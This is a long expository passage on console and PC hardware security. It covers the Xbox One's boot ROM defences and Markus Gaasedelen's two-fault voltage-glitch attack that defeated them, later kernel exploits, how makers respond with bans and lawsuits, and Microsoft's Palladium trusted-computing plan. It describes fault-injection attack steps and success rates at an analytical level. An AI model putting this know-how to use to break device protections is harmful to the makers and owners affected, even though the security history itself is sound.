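Microsoft also expected owners to tap the wires that carried data, so it encrypted the memory. But it seems to have trusted the wires that controlled the processor, such as the reset line and the clock. In 2005, most hackers also thought that glitching such a fast chip was impractical. Microsoft's trust became harder to defend after the 2007 timing attack showed what an owner could learn from the diagnostic contacts.

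## The Xbox One and boot code built to survive induced faults

Microsoft designed the Xbox One, launched in November 2013, on the assumption that owners would try to glitch it. Tony Chen helped found the company's online gaming service and moved to console security in 2011, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. Hackers published the Xbox 360's reset glitch the same year. Chen and his colleagues worked with AMD, which made the processor, and built what was probably the strongest defence any console maker had produced. The defence held for more than twelve years, and the attack that broke it needed two separate faults in a single start-up.

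### A security processor inside the main chip

The design that Chen described in 2019 aimed to prevent piracy and cheating by trusting nothing outside the console's custom AMD chip. It relied particularly on a small security processor in one corner of that chip. 3mdeb described this processor as a separate chip, but *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a page of technical notes by the hobbyists Emily, Torus and tuxuser, places it on the same silicon as the main processor. The difference matters because an owner can tap a connection between two chips, as Huang did on the first Xbox.

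The security processor starts first, and it reads, decrypts and checks the early stages of the software before it lets the main processor run. Emily and colleagues found that only code running on the security processor can use its keys. To open an encrypted package, the operating system apparently sends the package's header to the security processor, which decrypts the key for that package and sends it back. An attacker who controlled the operating system could therefore get the keys to individual packages, but not the keys that protect them all.

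Microsoft also made it hard for an attacker to make lasting changes to the console. The console keeps its operating system in read-only files, checks them at start-up and replaces them whole when it updates. According to 3mdeb, switching the console off and on therefore returns it to a trusted state. On the first Xbox, by contrast, an owner could replace two font files once and run unsigned code from then on. The Xbox One also re-encrypts game data with a different key before writing it to main memory.

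Microsoft was proud of the Xbox One's security. David Weston called the console "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", according to OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”*. In *Hardening with Hardware*, his slides on Windows security, he quoted one of Microsoft's old "immutable laws" of security, which held that a computer is no longer yours once an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. He added "We aspire to do more" and gave a later model, the Xbox One X, as the example.

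As another part of the defence, Microsoft let owners register as developers and switch an ordinary console into developer mode, where they could install their own programs. Many used it for emulators, which imitate older machines. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, recalled that Microsoft first charged about $20 for this access and later made it free.

The first Xbox used one security system to keep out Linux users, hobbyists and pirates, so all three groups had a reason to attack it. Steil reckoned that this tripled the number of attackers Microsoft faced. The Xbox One's developer mode let people run their own software without having to break the console's security. Microsoft could allow this safely because the hypervisor kept several operating systems apart, each in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer that cannot see the others). Developer mode used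 the virtual machine that ran apps, not the one that ran games.

### Keys that changed with each version

Microsoft relied on changing keys to stop a break of one version of the Xbox One's software from helping with the next.

3mdeb reported that the security processor records a hash of every start-up stage. Each key is available only during the stage that needs it, and then it disappears. The firm compared this to DICE, an industry scheme that builds keys in a chain. In such a scheme, if *K* is the current key and *h* is the hash of the next stage, the device calculates

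*K*′ = *F*(*K*, *h*),

where *F* is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The device then erases *K* and gives only *K*′ to the next stage.

Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in version 7 of the hypervisor to read that version's key. Microsoft then releases version 8, which has a different hash and therefore a different key. To calculate the new key, the attacker needs the earlier key *K*, but the console erased *K* before version 7 began to run, and he cannot calculate *K* from version 7's key. He has to find a new flaw in version 8 without being able to decrypt its code.

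The RE//verse abstract describes the Xbox One's keys as a "morphing key tree" that covers everything from the firmware to ordinary programs. Any such tree is weakest at its root. One global key, which protects the first loader and is connected with decrypting games, is available only while the boot ROM is running. An attacker who took control then would have it before any later key came into use.

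### An exploit that stopped at the apps

In the summer of 2024, Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an exploit for the Xbox One and its successors, the Xbox Series X and S. An owner started it from Game Script, an app in Microsoft's store. It used a flaw in the Windows kernel, which the console shares with PCs. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as a race condition. A program could change a value after the kernel checked it but before the kernel used it.

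The exploit gave its user full control of the virtual machine for apps. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reported that developer mode already opened this area and that one of the exploit's developers said it was not a jailbreak. The exploit did not affect the hypervisor or the start-up process. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw in the next version of the software, removed Game Script from its store and blocked existing copies.

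The exploit was well contained, though some protected content may have leaked. One commenter on Hacker News wrote that the exploit had let people copy games off the console in readable form, and that acquaintances then got the console's edition of *Minecraft* running on a PC. But nobody gained lasting control of a console, and owners who installed the update could no longer use the exploit.

### What Microsoft put in the boot ROM

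According to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, Chen said a boot ROM bug was the only software mistake the company could not recover from. The boot ROM held about 64 KB, including about 19 KB of code. The engineers kept the code simple, made it run straight through once, and audited it heavily. Nobody has publicly reported a programming error in it.

They also prepared for faults in correct code, with defences that The CyberSec Guru and Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describe:

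| Defence | What it was meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of signature on the next stage | Forgery by someone who had broken one kind |
| Memory protection with 12 separate regions | Diverted code reaching the rest of the security processor |
| Error checks on each instruction fetched | Running an instruction altered on its way from the ROM |
| 37 pauses of random length | Aiming a glitch at a particular instruction |
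| 13 checkpoints with a running hash | Skipping steps or running them out of order |
| No debugging ports and no status reports | Following the code from outside |
| No accessible reset line or clock control | The methods that had worked on the Xbox 360 |

The boot ROM executed roughly 300,000 instructions during start-up, about half of them only to create the pauses.

Memory protection limited what an attacker could do if a glitch succeeded anyway. Most of the boot ROM ran with few privileges, and each task could reach only the memory it needed. If a fault diverted the code that read the flash chip, for example, the attacker would control that task but could not access the keys or the rest of the security processor. According to the RE//verse abstract, Microsoft expected this code to withstand several well-aimed glitches from a persistent attacker.

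### Two faults in one start-up

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher who had worked on the first Xbox, turned to the Xbox One in early 2024. He had never glitched a chip before. Two years later, at the RE//verse conference, he demonstrated an attack he called Bliss.

At first, Gaasedelen could not see what the boot ROM was doing. He measured tiny changes in the chip's power consumption, which varies with the work it is doing, and from these he worked out a rough outline of the start-up. He got much better information from the Xbox 360's status reports, which Microsoft had left in the new boot ROM and turned off with a fuse. The chip read the fuse early in the start-up, before most of the random pauses, and a fault could disrupt this step like any other. When Gaasedelen disrupted it with a brief drop in voltage, the console began reporting its progress on unmarked contacts. Similar reports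 had helped people attack the Xbox 360 twice, and leaving them out of the code would have been safer.

The error checks on instructions did not prevent this. They confirmed that an instruction had arrived intact from the ROM, but according to The CyberSec Guru, the glitch corrupted it later, while the processor was decoding it.

Gaasedelen next looked for a way to run his own code. To load the next stage, the boot ROM copies a header from flash memory into protected memory. An attacker who owns the console can write anything to the flash chip, including this header. The copying routine uses several of the processor's internal storage slots and restores their old contents when it finishes. A fault during the restoration left Gaasedelen's data in the slots, and the processor used part of it as the address of the next instruction to run. The result resembled the overflow on the Nintendo Switch,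 although here the code had correctly limited how much it copied.

This diverted the processor, but memory protection confined Gaasedelen's code to the task that read the flash chip. He needed another fault to get round that protection.

The boot ROM sets up its 12 memory regions in a loop and then turns on memory protection. Gaasedelen found that a glitch during the loop could make the processor leave it early and skip the instruction that turned on the protection. Bliss uses this fault first and the copying fault a moment later. Without memory protection, the diverted code can overwrite values saved by the most privileged part of the boot ROM and take full control of the security processor before the boot ROM reaches the signature check.

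### How good the odds were

Semiconductor Engineering put the success rate of each fault at about 1%. If the faults are independent, both succeed in about one start-up in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). By the formula used for the Xbox 360, an attacker has an even chance of success within about 6,900 tries and a 95% chance within 30,000. The Xbox 360's glitch worked about once in four tries.

These figures are for the tuned attack. Gaasedelen needed millions of restarts to find settings that worked. Switching off the memory protection changed the conditions for the copying fault, so he had to search for its settings again. The restarts wore out several flash chips on his test boards. He also used AI to write programs that simulated the boot ROM and the parts around it, so he could try ideas before testing them on a console.

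Gaasedelen's search would have taken far longer if he had remained unable to see what was happening inside the chip. If each fault has 1,000 possible settings and only one is right, an attacker who can tell when either fault has worked needs to test at most 2,000 settings. An attacker who learns something only when both work together may have to test all one million combinations. The status reports and the console's error messages put Gaasedelen much closer to the easier case, so the failure of the fuse meant to silence the console probably did more damage than it first seemed to.

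The CyberSec Guru reported that the finished attack took between one and 30 minutes. To fit 10,000 tries into half an hour, a console would have to restart five to six times a second. This is plausible because both faults come early in the start-up, though Gaasedelen may also have improved on the 1% rates by then.

Memory protection thus made the attack about 100 times slower, but that was not enough to stop someone who could retry automatically. A third barrier of the same strength would have lowered the odds to one in a million, or about two days of restarts at the same pace. That is too long to wait to play a game, but someone who wanted to read a console's secrets would need to succeed only once and might leave it running over a weekend.

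### What Gaasedelen gained and on which consoles

Bliss takes over the boot ROM before the ROM derives any keys, so the changing keys could not limit the damage. In his demonstration, Gaasedelen read out the console's fuses and used its encryption hardware to decrypt each early start-up stage. An attacker can then alter any later stage, including the hypervisor and the operating systems, and run unsigned code at every level. Checks against old versions do not help either, because they also happen later.

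Gaasedelen said that Microsoft cannot patch the flaw, according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026). An attacker has to open the console, solder a few wires to it and repeat the glitch at each start-up. The parts are cheap, so Bliss costs much less per console than the $600 Microsoft had aimed for, though skilled labour would add to the price. By 2026 this hardly mattered to Microsoft's sales, because the Xbox One was at least one hardware generation old, and two by some counts.

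Gaasedelen said he was not interested in piracy and had stopped playing video games. He expected the attack to be useful for preserving software and repairing old machines. For example, Microsoft had paired each disc drive with its console, so an owner could not simply replace a broken drive. Bliss can remove the pairing and revive consoles whose flash memory has failed.

Gaasedelen demonstrated the attack only on the original 2013 hardware, and told his audience that it did not apply to the Xbox One S, the Xbox One X or the Series consoles, according to KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked*. By the end of 2014, Microsoft had switched on circuits that detect sudden drops in voltage. The later models also use separate processors to control the reset and handle security. Gaasedelen suspected that an attacker might be able to glitch the step that decides whether the voltage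 monitors are active, just as he had glitched the step that silenced the status reports, but he had no plans to try.

### Why it lasted twelve years

Hacker News commenters disagreed about why Bliss had taken so long to arrive. Some thought hardly anyone had wanted to break the Xbox One. Most of its games were also on PC, often in better versions, so pirates and cheaters could work there instead, and hobbyists had developer mode. Another commenter replied that the people who had broken the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor too, but "they were just outgunned".

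Gaasedelen's experience supports both sides. He was a beginner at glitching, and he succeeded after two years with one main target. A few experienced hackers who cared as much as he did could perhaps have succeeded well before 2026, especially since the 2013 consoles did not benefit from the voltage monitors. However, his success rates directly measure the difficulty of the attack, regardless of how many people were interested. A glitch that works once in 10,000 attempts after millions of tuning runs is much harder than one that works once in four. He also had AI tools that were not available when the console was new.

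The cheap attacks probably failed because of the console's engineering, and few people tried an expensive one because there was little interest. Microsoft was partly responsible for that lack of interest because it offered developer mode and sold its games for PCs, though the second decision had more to do with business than with security.

A boot ROM may also survive because attackers have an easier way in. The PlayStation 4 went on sale the same month as the Xbox One, and hackers took over its operating system several times through its web browser and network software. Prado knew of no public break of the PlayStation 4's hardware root of trust. People who could already run copied games on the console had little need to attack its boot ROM. On the Xbox One, the software above the boot ROM resisted attack well enough that Gaasedelen had to attack the boot ROM itself.

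## What makers could do after a break

Makers kept selling consoles and games after hackers had broken the hardware. They had five ways to limit the damage.

| Tool | What it can repair | What it cannot repair | How fast it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firmware, with fuses to block the old | Flaws in the operating system, hypervisor and later loaders | Flaws in the boot ROM, and consoles that stay offline | Six days after Microsoft learned of the Xbox 360's hypervisor flaw, 19 days after hackers published the Switch 2's |
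| New keys for new games | Copying of later games on old firmware | Games already sold | About a month on the PlayStation 3 |
| Revised chips | Boot ROM flaws in new units | Units already sold | Three months for the Switch, about three years for the Xbox 360's glitch |
| Exclusion from online services | Cheating and copied games online | Anything an owner does offline | Sometimes at the next connection |
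| The courts | Open sale of modchips and similar tools | Knowledge already published | About three months against Hotz, 18 against Team Xecuter |

### Repairing the console itself

New firmware works well against flaws in code that the maker can replace. Sony soon countered the PSJailbreak dongle with firmware 3.50, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. But an attacker who controls the boot ROM can alter new firmware too. Nintendo Life (2019) reported that hackers defeated version 7.0.0 of the Switch's firmware within four hours of its release in January 2019.

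If a maker's signing key leaks, rejecting everything signed with it would block every game its customers have bought. The maker could instead have the console accept the leaked key only for a whitelist of old games. GamesIndustry.biz wrote that compiling such a list for the PlayStation 3 would be an enormous job and that hackers would add their own programs to it. The second objection applies mainly to consoles that hackers already control. Sony could sign the list with a new key, and a console whose earlier start-up stages were still secure would reject an altered copy.

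A revised chip helps only with consoles the maker has yet to build, though these may be most of the consoles it ever sells. Hackers published the Switch's boot ROM flaw 13 months after launch, and Nintendo sold roughly nine in ten of its Switches after that. But the vulnerable units remain in circulation, and a hacker needs only one to decrypt software and study it.

### Moving the decision to the maker's server

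All these repairs still rely on the owner's console to control what it runs. A maker controls access to its online services from computers on its own premises, where the owner cannot glitch them or rewrite their memory. The researchers Specter and ChendoChap, interviewed in Help Net Security's *Inside console security*, said that much of what a PlayStation's security processors do is protect Sony's network from hacked consoles.

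TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”* describes the Switch's online authorisation system, which the hacker SciresM worked out in 2018. The console first checks its internet connection. It then asks Nintendo's server for a token that lets the device go online, and identifies itself with a unique certificate that the factory put into a protected part of its processor. Next, the server authorises the player's account. Finally, the console requests a second token for the game and sends evidence that the player has a genuine copy.

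For a downloaded game, the evidence is a ticket that identifies the game, the console and the account that bought it. Suppose Anna buys a game and Ben copies it, with its ticket, to his Switch. When Ben goes online, the ticket identifies Anna's console but the certificate identifies his. If he edits the ticket to identify his console, Nintendo's signature on it no longer matches. The server can detect either mismatch and ban his console, and changing his software does not affect the comparison.

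Game cards have unique certificates too. If an owner copies a card and somebody uses the copy online, Nintendo can ban the card itself, according to Game Developer's *Following hardware exploit, Nintendo bans Switch consoles with pirated games* (2018). Buyers of used games worried that a seller could keep a copy and leave them with a card that no longer works online.

The system still depends on a secret inside the console, and an attacker who has taken over a Switch may be able to copy its certificate. But Nintendo can block that certificate without affecting other consoles. Microsoft could not do this with the original Xbox, because every console shared the same key. On its earlier handheld, the 3DS, Nintendo could not even tell which console had sent a request.

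A server can verify purchases more reliably than it can detect tampering. Nintendo signed the ticket and can verify it, but a server needs information from the console to find out whether it is running altered software. Microsoft's terms for Xbox Live, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, let the company send programs to a console to look for modifications. An attacker who controls the console can try to falsify what those programs report. Attestation is meant to prevent this, but it relies on the same root of trust that the attacker may have broken.

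### Ban waves

Microsoft warned in November 2008 that it would permanently ban modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live. It had already acted against "a small percentage" of consoles when the service had more than 14 million members, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing*. A much-publicised wave of bans followed in November 2009. Microsoft said it had again removed a small percentage, this time of more than 20 million members, but refused to give a number, according to The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009).

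Digital Trends cited industry estimates of 600,000 to a million, or 3% to 5% of the membership. Kotaku traced the higher figure to the magazine InformationWeek, and EFF reported that Microsoft had rejected it. The number of members may differ from the number of consoles, since several people can share one machine.

The bans applied to the console, so an owner could not get around them by opening another account. Many owners sold their banned machines on eBay and Craigslist, which passed the penalty on to buyers who did not know about the ban. The bans coincided with the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, and a law firm looking for clients suggested that Microsoft had waited in order to collect more subscriptions first, according to MTLR's *Microsoft Bans ‘Modded’ XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009). The timing made the punishment harsher, because many owners wanted to play the new game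 online.

Nintendo acted sooner with the Switch 2. Tom's Hardware's *After just 12 days, Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 console accounts* reported bans on people who had used the MIG Flash, a cartridge that loads copies of original Switch games. Some of these users said they had copied only games they owned. Notebookcheck reported that banned users lost online multiplayer, Nintendo's shop and cloud backups but could still play offline. A factory reset did not lift the ban, according to BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles*.

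A server can also wrongly ban many customers at once. On 5 September 2026, Switch 2 owners who denied any piracy began reporting bans. Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games* mentions at least 150 complaints on one Chinese social network. It also describes a Japanese customer who had bought the console and games from a large retailer two days earlier. A support agent told this customer that illegal software was to blame. GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans* reports that by 7 September owners were getting their access back and support staff were blaming a server error, though Nintendo had made no public statement. The bans could be reversed, unlike the damage that Microsoft's 2009 update did to some Xbox 360s.

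### Nintendo's power to disable a Switch 2

In May 2025, a month before the Switch 2's launch, Nintendo changed its account agreement. Nintendo may now make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" if a customer tampers with its services or bypasses their protections, according to the text quoted in Above the Law (2025). The Switch 2's own agreement says the same about the console, according to BGR's *Yes, Nintendo Can Brick Your Switch 2*. TechRadar noted that the British version is milder. The original Switch's agreement had warned only that a modified console might stop working after an update, whereas the new terms let Nintendo disable a console deliberately.

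Miles Wilson of the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns against such controls, objected that Nintendo could use this power at its sole discretion. *New Nintendo DRM bans consoles, makes users beg for forgiveness* (Wilson, 2025) called the update Nintendo's most aggressive yet. The reported bans have disabled Switch 2 consoles only "in part", by cutting them off from online services. Nintendo may not have built a way to switch off a whole console remotely. If it has, Above the Law pointed out, a hacker who gained control of that mechanism could disable every Switch 2. A console that never went online would not receive the command.

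The law may also limit what makers can do. Nintendo Life (2025) reported that São Paulo's consumer protection agency filed a complaint asking Nintendo to drop the policy. The lawyer Zapater described an earlier case in which a Brazilian small claims court stopped a console company from blocking a customer's machine because the penalty was disproportionate. The judgment did not set a precedent.

### What staying offline costs

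A pirate who plays alone can disconnect his console before he runs a copied game and never reconnect it, but he gives up online play, the shop, cloud backups and official updates. Nintendo's *Circumvention Devices* states that the company's warranty does not cover damage from unauthorised devices. A pirate with a banned Switch 2 also cannot install games from Game-Key Cards, which are cartridges that hold no game and only let the owner download one. As more games need a download or a recent update, he loses more by staying offline.

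A pirate can avoid most of these losses by keeping a second, unmodified console for online play. The Switch 2 cost $450 at launch, the price of seven or eight $60 games, so someone who would otherwise have bought more than that still saves money. Banned consoles sell at a discount, and a pirate who plays offline loses little by using one.

Bans work better against cheaters, because cheaters need other players. Once a maker bans a cheater's console, the cheater has to buy another to keep cheating against them, and the maker may ban that one too.

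### The courts

Sony sued George Hotz for posting information and software that it said could defeat the PlayStation 3's security. A federal court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction ordering him to take the material down. According to the joint statement in PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case*, the two sides agreed in principle on 31 March 2011. They announced the settlement in April. Hotz accepted a permanent injunction but denied wrongdoing. The court had not yet ruled on his objection to its jurisdiction over him, so the case ended without a ruling on any legal question about publishing a key.

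The injunction also applied only to Hotz, not to the people who had already copied the key or the group that published the next layer's keys in 2012.

The American case against Team Xecuter targeted a business. A grand jury indicted Max Louarn, Yuanning Chen and Gary Bowser in August 2020 for conspiracy and for selling devices that defeated console security. Bowser, a Canadian who ran the group's websites and answered customers' questions, pleaded guilty to two charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced* reports that a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison in February 2022. He agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and $10 million to settle its civil suit, according to Engadget's *Bowser sentenced to 40-month prison sentence for video game crimes*.

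Prosecutors had asked for a five-year sentence for Bowser, partly to deter others from continuing the group's work, while his lawyers asked for 19 months. TorrentFreak (2022) reported the defence's argument that Bowser was not the mastermind and that others had made the big profits. The Justice Department said the group had more than a dozen members around the world. When the judge sentenced Bowser, neither Louarn nor Chen was in American federal custody.

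The IPR Center (2022), a US government body that coordinates action against piracy, said that the investigation and its website seizures had "effectively shut-down" the leading producer of modchips. York University mentions a settlement in which Nintendo won $2 million from another seller, Uberchips. Such cases can put a company out of business and make shops wary of selling modchips openly, but they do not stop other people from reproducing a method. After hobbyists released their free alternative to Team Xecuter's Switch modchip in 2023, anyone willing to follow published instructions could modify a Switch for less than before the prosecution.

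### How many consoles owners modified

There are no reliable figures for the share of any console's owners who modified it. Makers rarely say how many machines they have banned, and their servers cannot detect modified consoles that stay offline. Prosecutors put the losses from Team Xecuter's devices at more than $65 million, but the number of users cannot be worked out from that figure.

The best count comes from Team Twiizers, a hacking group whose members later formed fail0verflow. The group made the Homebrew Channel, which let owners of Nintendo's Wii run unsigned software. From the summer of 2010, new versions reported each installation when they checked for updates. *The scope of Homebrew Channel* (mha, 2010) reports 192,708 consoles in the first 24 days and 593,658 by 5 November. The total was still growing by about 4,800 a day that autumn.

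Nintendo reported selling 89.36 million Wiis by some point in 2011, so the November count was about 0.7% of them. The true share was higher, because the count left out offline consoles and older versions of the program. The developers later wrote of "millions of users" on their blog, HackMii, which would mean at least 2%. These figures are also a poor measure of piracy, because some people installed the program only for homemade software, and pirates with modchips did not need it.

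### How much leakage a maker can tolerate

A console maker can tolerate piracy at rates like these. Suppose 5% of owners, the upper estimate for the Xbox Live bans, stop paying for games. If they would have bought as many as everyone else, the maker loses 5% of its income from games, and less if some of them would never have paid. If bans then persuade two-fifths of them to buy games again, the loss falls to 3%. Any measure that reduces piracy recovers some income, even if many owners can get round it.

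Other rules forbid something that does its full harm the first time anyone does it. If each owner independently has a chance *q* of breaking such a rule, the chance that nobody among *N* owners breaks it is

(1 − *q*)^*N*.

At the Wii's rate of 0.7%, a group of 100 owners has about an even chance of containing no violator, and a group of 1,000 has about a one in 1,100 chance. To keep the risk of any violation among 1,000 owners below 1%, the maker would have to hold the rate, *q*, to about one in 100,000.

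Console makers already face this problem when they try to keep a game's contents secret. One person with a hacked console can copy the game and post it online, and banning that console does not remove the copy. The maker's business survives because most customers have consoles that won't run the copy. Those millions of intact consoles would not help if the copy were dangerous in itself.

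## Palladium and the attempt to put a root of trust in every PC

Film studios, like console makers, have trouble keeping content from leaking. Peter Biddle, who represented Microsoft in industry groups on copy protection, began thinking about the problem around 1997. He concluded that software alone could not enforce rules on information once it was on somebody else's PC. He also thought films and medical records posed the same technical problem, since in both cases one party hands over information and wants the other to follow its rules. Seth Schoen, a technologist at EFF, recorded this history in notes after a 2002 meeting with Microsoft. Hettinga (2002) forwarded the notes to a mailing list in *Palladium summary*.

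Palladium was Microsoft's plan to build a root of trust into ordinary PCs. The company announced it in 2002, defended it for two years and then released only a small part of it.

### The alliance and the Microsoft project

In October 1999 Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) to write a common standard for PC hardware security. In their press release, they gave the growth of online trade as the reason and promised that a computer's owner would keep "complete control over information" on the machine. Metzger (1999) forwarded the release to other cryptographers in *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join*.

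By the following April the alliance had about 70 members, who had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn its plans, according to The Register's *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* (2000). Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, wrote in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that Intel had planned to build such functions into its processors by 2000 and had put a readable serial number in the Pentium III as a first step. He traced the alliance to the public's bad reaction, after which Intel looked for partners.

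The alliance specified a security chip, the TPM, and IBM was selling laptops with an early version by May 2002. A new body, the Trusted Computing Group, took over the specifications in April 2003 and invited the alliance's 200 members to join (Fisher 2003, *Trusted Computing Group Forms*).

Palladium was a much larger design that needed a chip of this kind. According to *Microsoft Unveils Palladium* (Bekker, 2002), Microsoft revealed it to Newsweek in June 2002, after Intel and AMD had signed on. John Manferdelli, the project's head, said in an interview published by Microsoft (2002) a week later that it had grown out of work on protecting online films. He expected the first users to be banks, governments and health services. Microsoft renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base in January 2003, but most people kept calling it Palladium.

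### A second system beside Windows

Unlike a console, a Palladium PC would have run any software, including Linux and viruses. But it would have kept certain programs in a protected area where other software could not interfere with them.

Windows itself could not provide that area. *A Trusted Open Platform*, published in July 2003 by England, Lampson and colleagues, pointed out that a mass-market operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, many of them in drivers from other companies, and that a single error can defeat every access rule. The designers therefore planned a second, much smaller kernel called the nexus. It would run beside Windows on the same processor and host small protected programs called agents.

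The processor and chipset would reserve memory for the nexus and its agents. Windows could not read this memory, even if an attacker had taken Windows over. New keyboards would encrypt each keystroke until it reached the protected area, and agents could draw on a part of the screen that other programs could not cover or copy. The 2002 design left sound unprotected, so an owner could still have recorded music as it played.

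Sealed storage and attestation both needed a way to identify software. When the nexus started, the hardware would compute a hash of the nexus, *N*, which the security chip would hold until the nexus stopped.

To seal a piece of data *x*, the chip adds a random number *r* and the hash *N* of the nexus that may read it. It then encrypts all three with a key *K* that is unique to the chip and never leaves it:

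*C* = *E*(*K*; *r*, *N*, *x*).

The result, *C*, can be stored on an ordinary disk. To unseal it, the chip decrypts *C* and compares the *N* inside with the hash of the nexus now running. If they differ, the chip returns an error. Decryption fails on another PC because its chip has a different *K*. The random number makes every result different, so a program cannot recognise the machine by repeatedly sealing the same blank text.

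For attestation, the chip has a private key and a certificate from its manufacturer. It uses the key to sign a statement containing the hash of the running software and a message from whoever requested the attestation. The nexus would offer both services to its agents, using each agent's own hash.

Identifying software by its hash complicates updates, because a corrected nexus could not unseal data the old one had sealed. England and colleagues proposed that the old nexus accept a signed notice containing its successor's hash, then reseal the data for the successor.

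### A document that opens only on approved software

Suppose a drug company wants to show its trial results to Clara, an outside consultant, without letting her copy them. It approves one viewing program, which has no print or copy command.

Clara starts the viewer, which runs as an agent on the nexus, and requests the results from the company's server. The server sends back a random number that it has never used before. The viewer creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in isolated memory. Her PC then signs a statement containing the server's number, the new public key and the hashes of the nexus and the viewer.

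The server checks the chip's certificate, the signature and the number, and looks up both hashes in its list of approved software. Everything matches, so the server encrypts the document with the viewer's public key and sends it. Clara can read the results on the protected part of her screen. The viewer seals the document's key under its own hash and leaves the encrypted file on her disk.

Clara then alters the viewer to add a print command. She can run the altered program, but it has a different hash. When it tries to open the file on her disk, unsealing fails. When it requests a fresh copy from the server, her PC's statement contains the new hash, which is not on the list, so the server refuses to send one.

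Editing the statement would invalidate its signature, and resending the old one would give the server the wrong random number. According to the notes Hettinga forwarded, an owner could refuse to reveal which nexus was running but could not lie about it without tampering with the hardware. If Clara refuses to send a statement, she won't get the document, but if she sends a valid one and opens the document, she could still photograph the screen.

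### Who would make the rules

Anderson objected mainly that this design moved final control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software on it. He described a law firm that has received protected documents from a thousand clients. To switch from Microsoft Office to a rival, the firm would need a signed certificate from each client, so Microsoft could raise its prices without losing the firm.

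He also expected censorship to expand in stages. Police would first get a court order to delete an indecent picture of a child from every protected PC. People suing for libel would then ask for the same remedy, and eventually a dictator's secret police would use it to erase everything a dissident had written.

In a technical FAQ, Microsoft (2003) denied that Palladium would force people to run only approved software. The security chip would not be involved in starting Windows or deciding which ordinary programs could load. The design had no way to find or delete files, and no protected program could monitor or disable another without the user's permission. Microsoft also promised to publish the nexus's source code.

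These denials were accurate, but they did not address Anderson's worry about what software companies would build on Palladium. Clara's viewer could regularly download a list of banned documents and refuse to display any document on it. She could remove that function only by changing the viewer, and the changed viewer could not open her documents. Microsoft acknowledged in the FAQ that a program might require a signed licence before running, and said this would be the program's own policy.

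David Safford of IBM Research complained in *tcpa rebuttal* that Anderson had lumped together the alliance's chip, Palladium and copy protection. He argued that trusted computing, like encryption, was a tool that could protect good programs or bad ones. The comparison works for sealed storage, which is a form of encryption, but less well for attestation, because encryption does not show strangers which programs a person is running.

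In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) was more sympathetic to the design than Anderson was. He corrected the common belief that it would stop existing software from running, and praised sealed storage as a clever solution to an old problem. But he thought attestation would take away a freedom that PC owners had without noticing it. When banks insisted on Microsoft's browser, people set other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would let the banks detect this.

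Microsoft replied that owners could switch the new features off. Anderson answered that a PC with them switched off would not get the keys to its owner's files or bank account, and predicted that by 2008 the consequences of switching them off might be intolerable.

The privacy group EPIC raised a separate objection in *Microsoft Palladium*. It had obtained government documents saying that the technology embedded "unique machine identifiers", and warned that others could use these to track people, as they could with Intel's serial number. Microsoft confirmed that every chip would have a unique key pair that could identify the PC. It proposed that the PC identify itself with this key pair only to an intermediary, which would certify random keys for use with websites. The websites could not then recognise the PC, but Microsoft acknowledged that the intermediary could record which random keys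 belonged to which chip. EPIC's concern therefore still applied to a few intermediaries, though no longer to every website.

### Letting owners override the statement

Schoen first sketched a remedy in October 2002, in Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy*. He called it Owner Override. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, he explained that an owner physically at the computer could tell the chip to sign a statement containing hashes of the owner's choice instead of the real ones.

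A virus could not do this, because it could not prove that it was the owner at the keyboard. If a virus altered Clara's viewer without her knowledge, the drug company's server would detect the change. If Clara altered the viewer herself, she could have her PC report the approved hash and get the document anyway. On a PC that the drug company had lent her, the company would hold the owner's credentials, so its rules would still bind her.

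Schoen acknowledged that games companies could not then use attestation to keep out cheats, and that research projects could not rely on it to verify calculations done on volunteers' PCs. In general, nobody could use it to enforce rules against a machine's owner, and the proposed rules for AI chips would also depend on such enforcement. The alliance's members resisted the idea, presumably because some of them wanted to use attestation in these ways.

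In a 2003 discussion of Owner Override for Stanford CIS, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold compared it with using the law to limit the misuse of attestation and could not decide which was better. He noted that companies could easily disguise an anti-competitive motive as a security requirement. A reader of Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* doubted that an override needed the companies' consent, since the history of modchips suggested that somebody would soon provide one without it.

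### Cancelled, or only redesigned

In May 2003 Microsoft showed hardware makers a working nexus and promised that selected customers could test the system the following year. But on 4 May 2004, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft executives had confirmed the project was cancelled. It quoted a product manager, Mario Juarez, as saying that the company was still working out how to include the technology in Longhorn, the next version of Windows.

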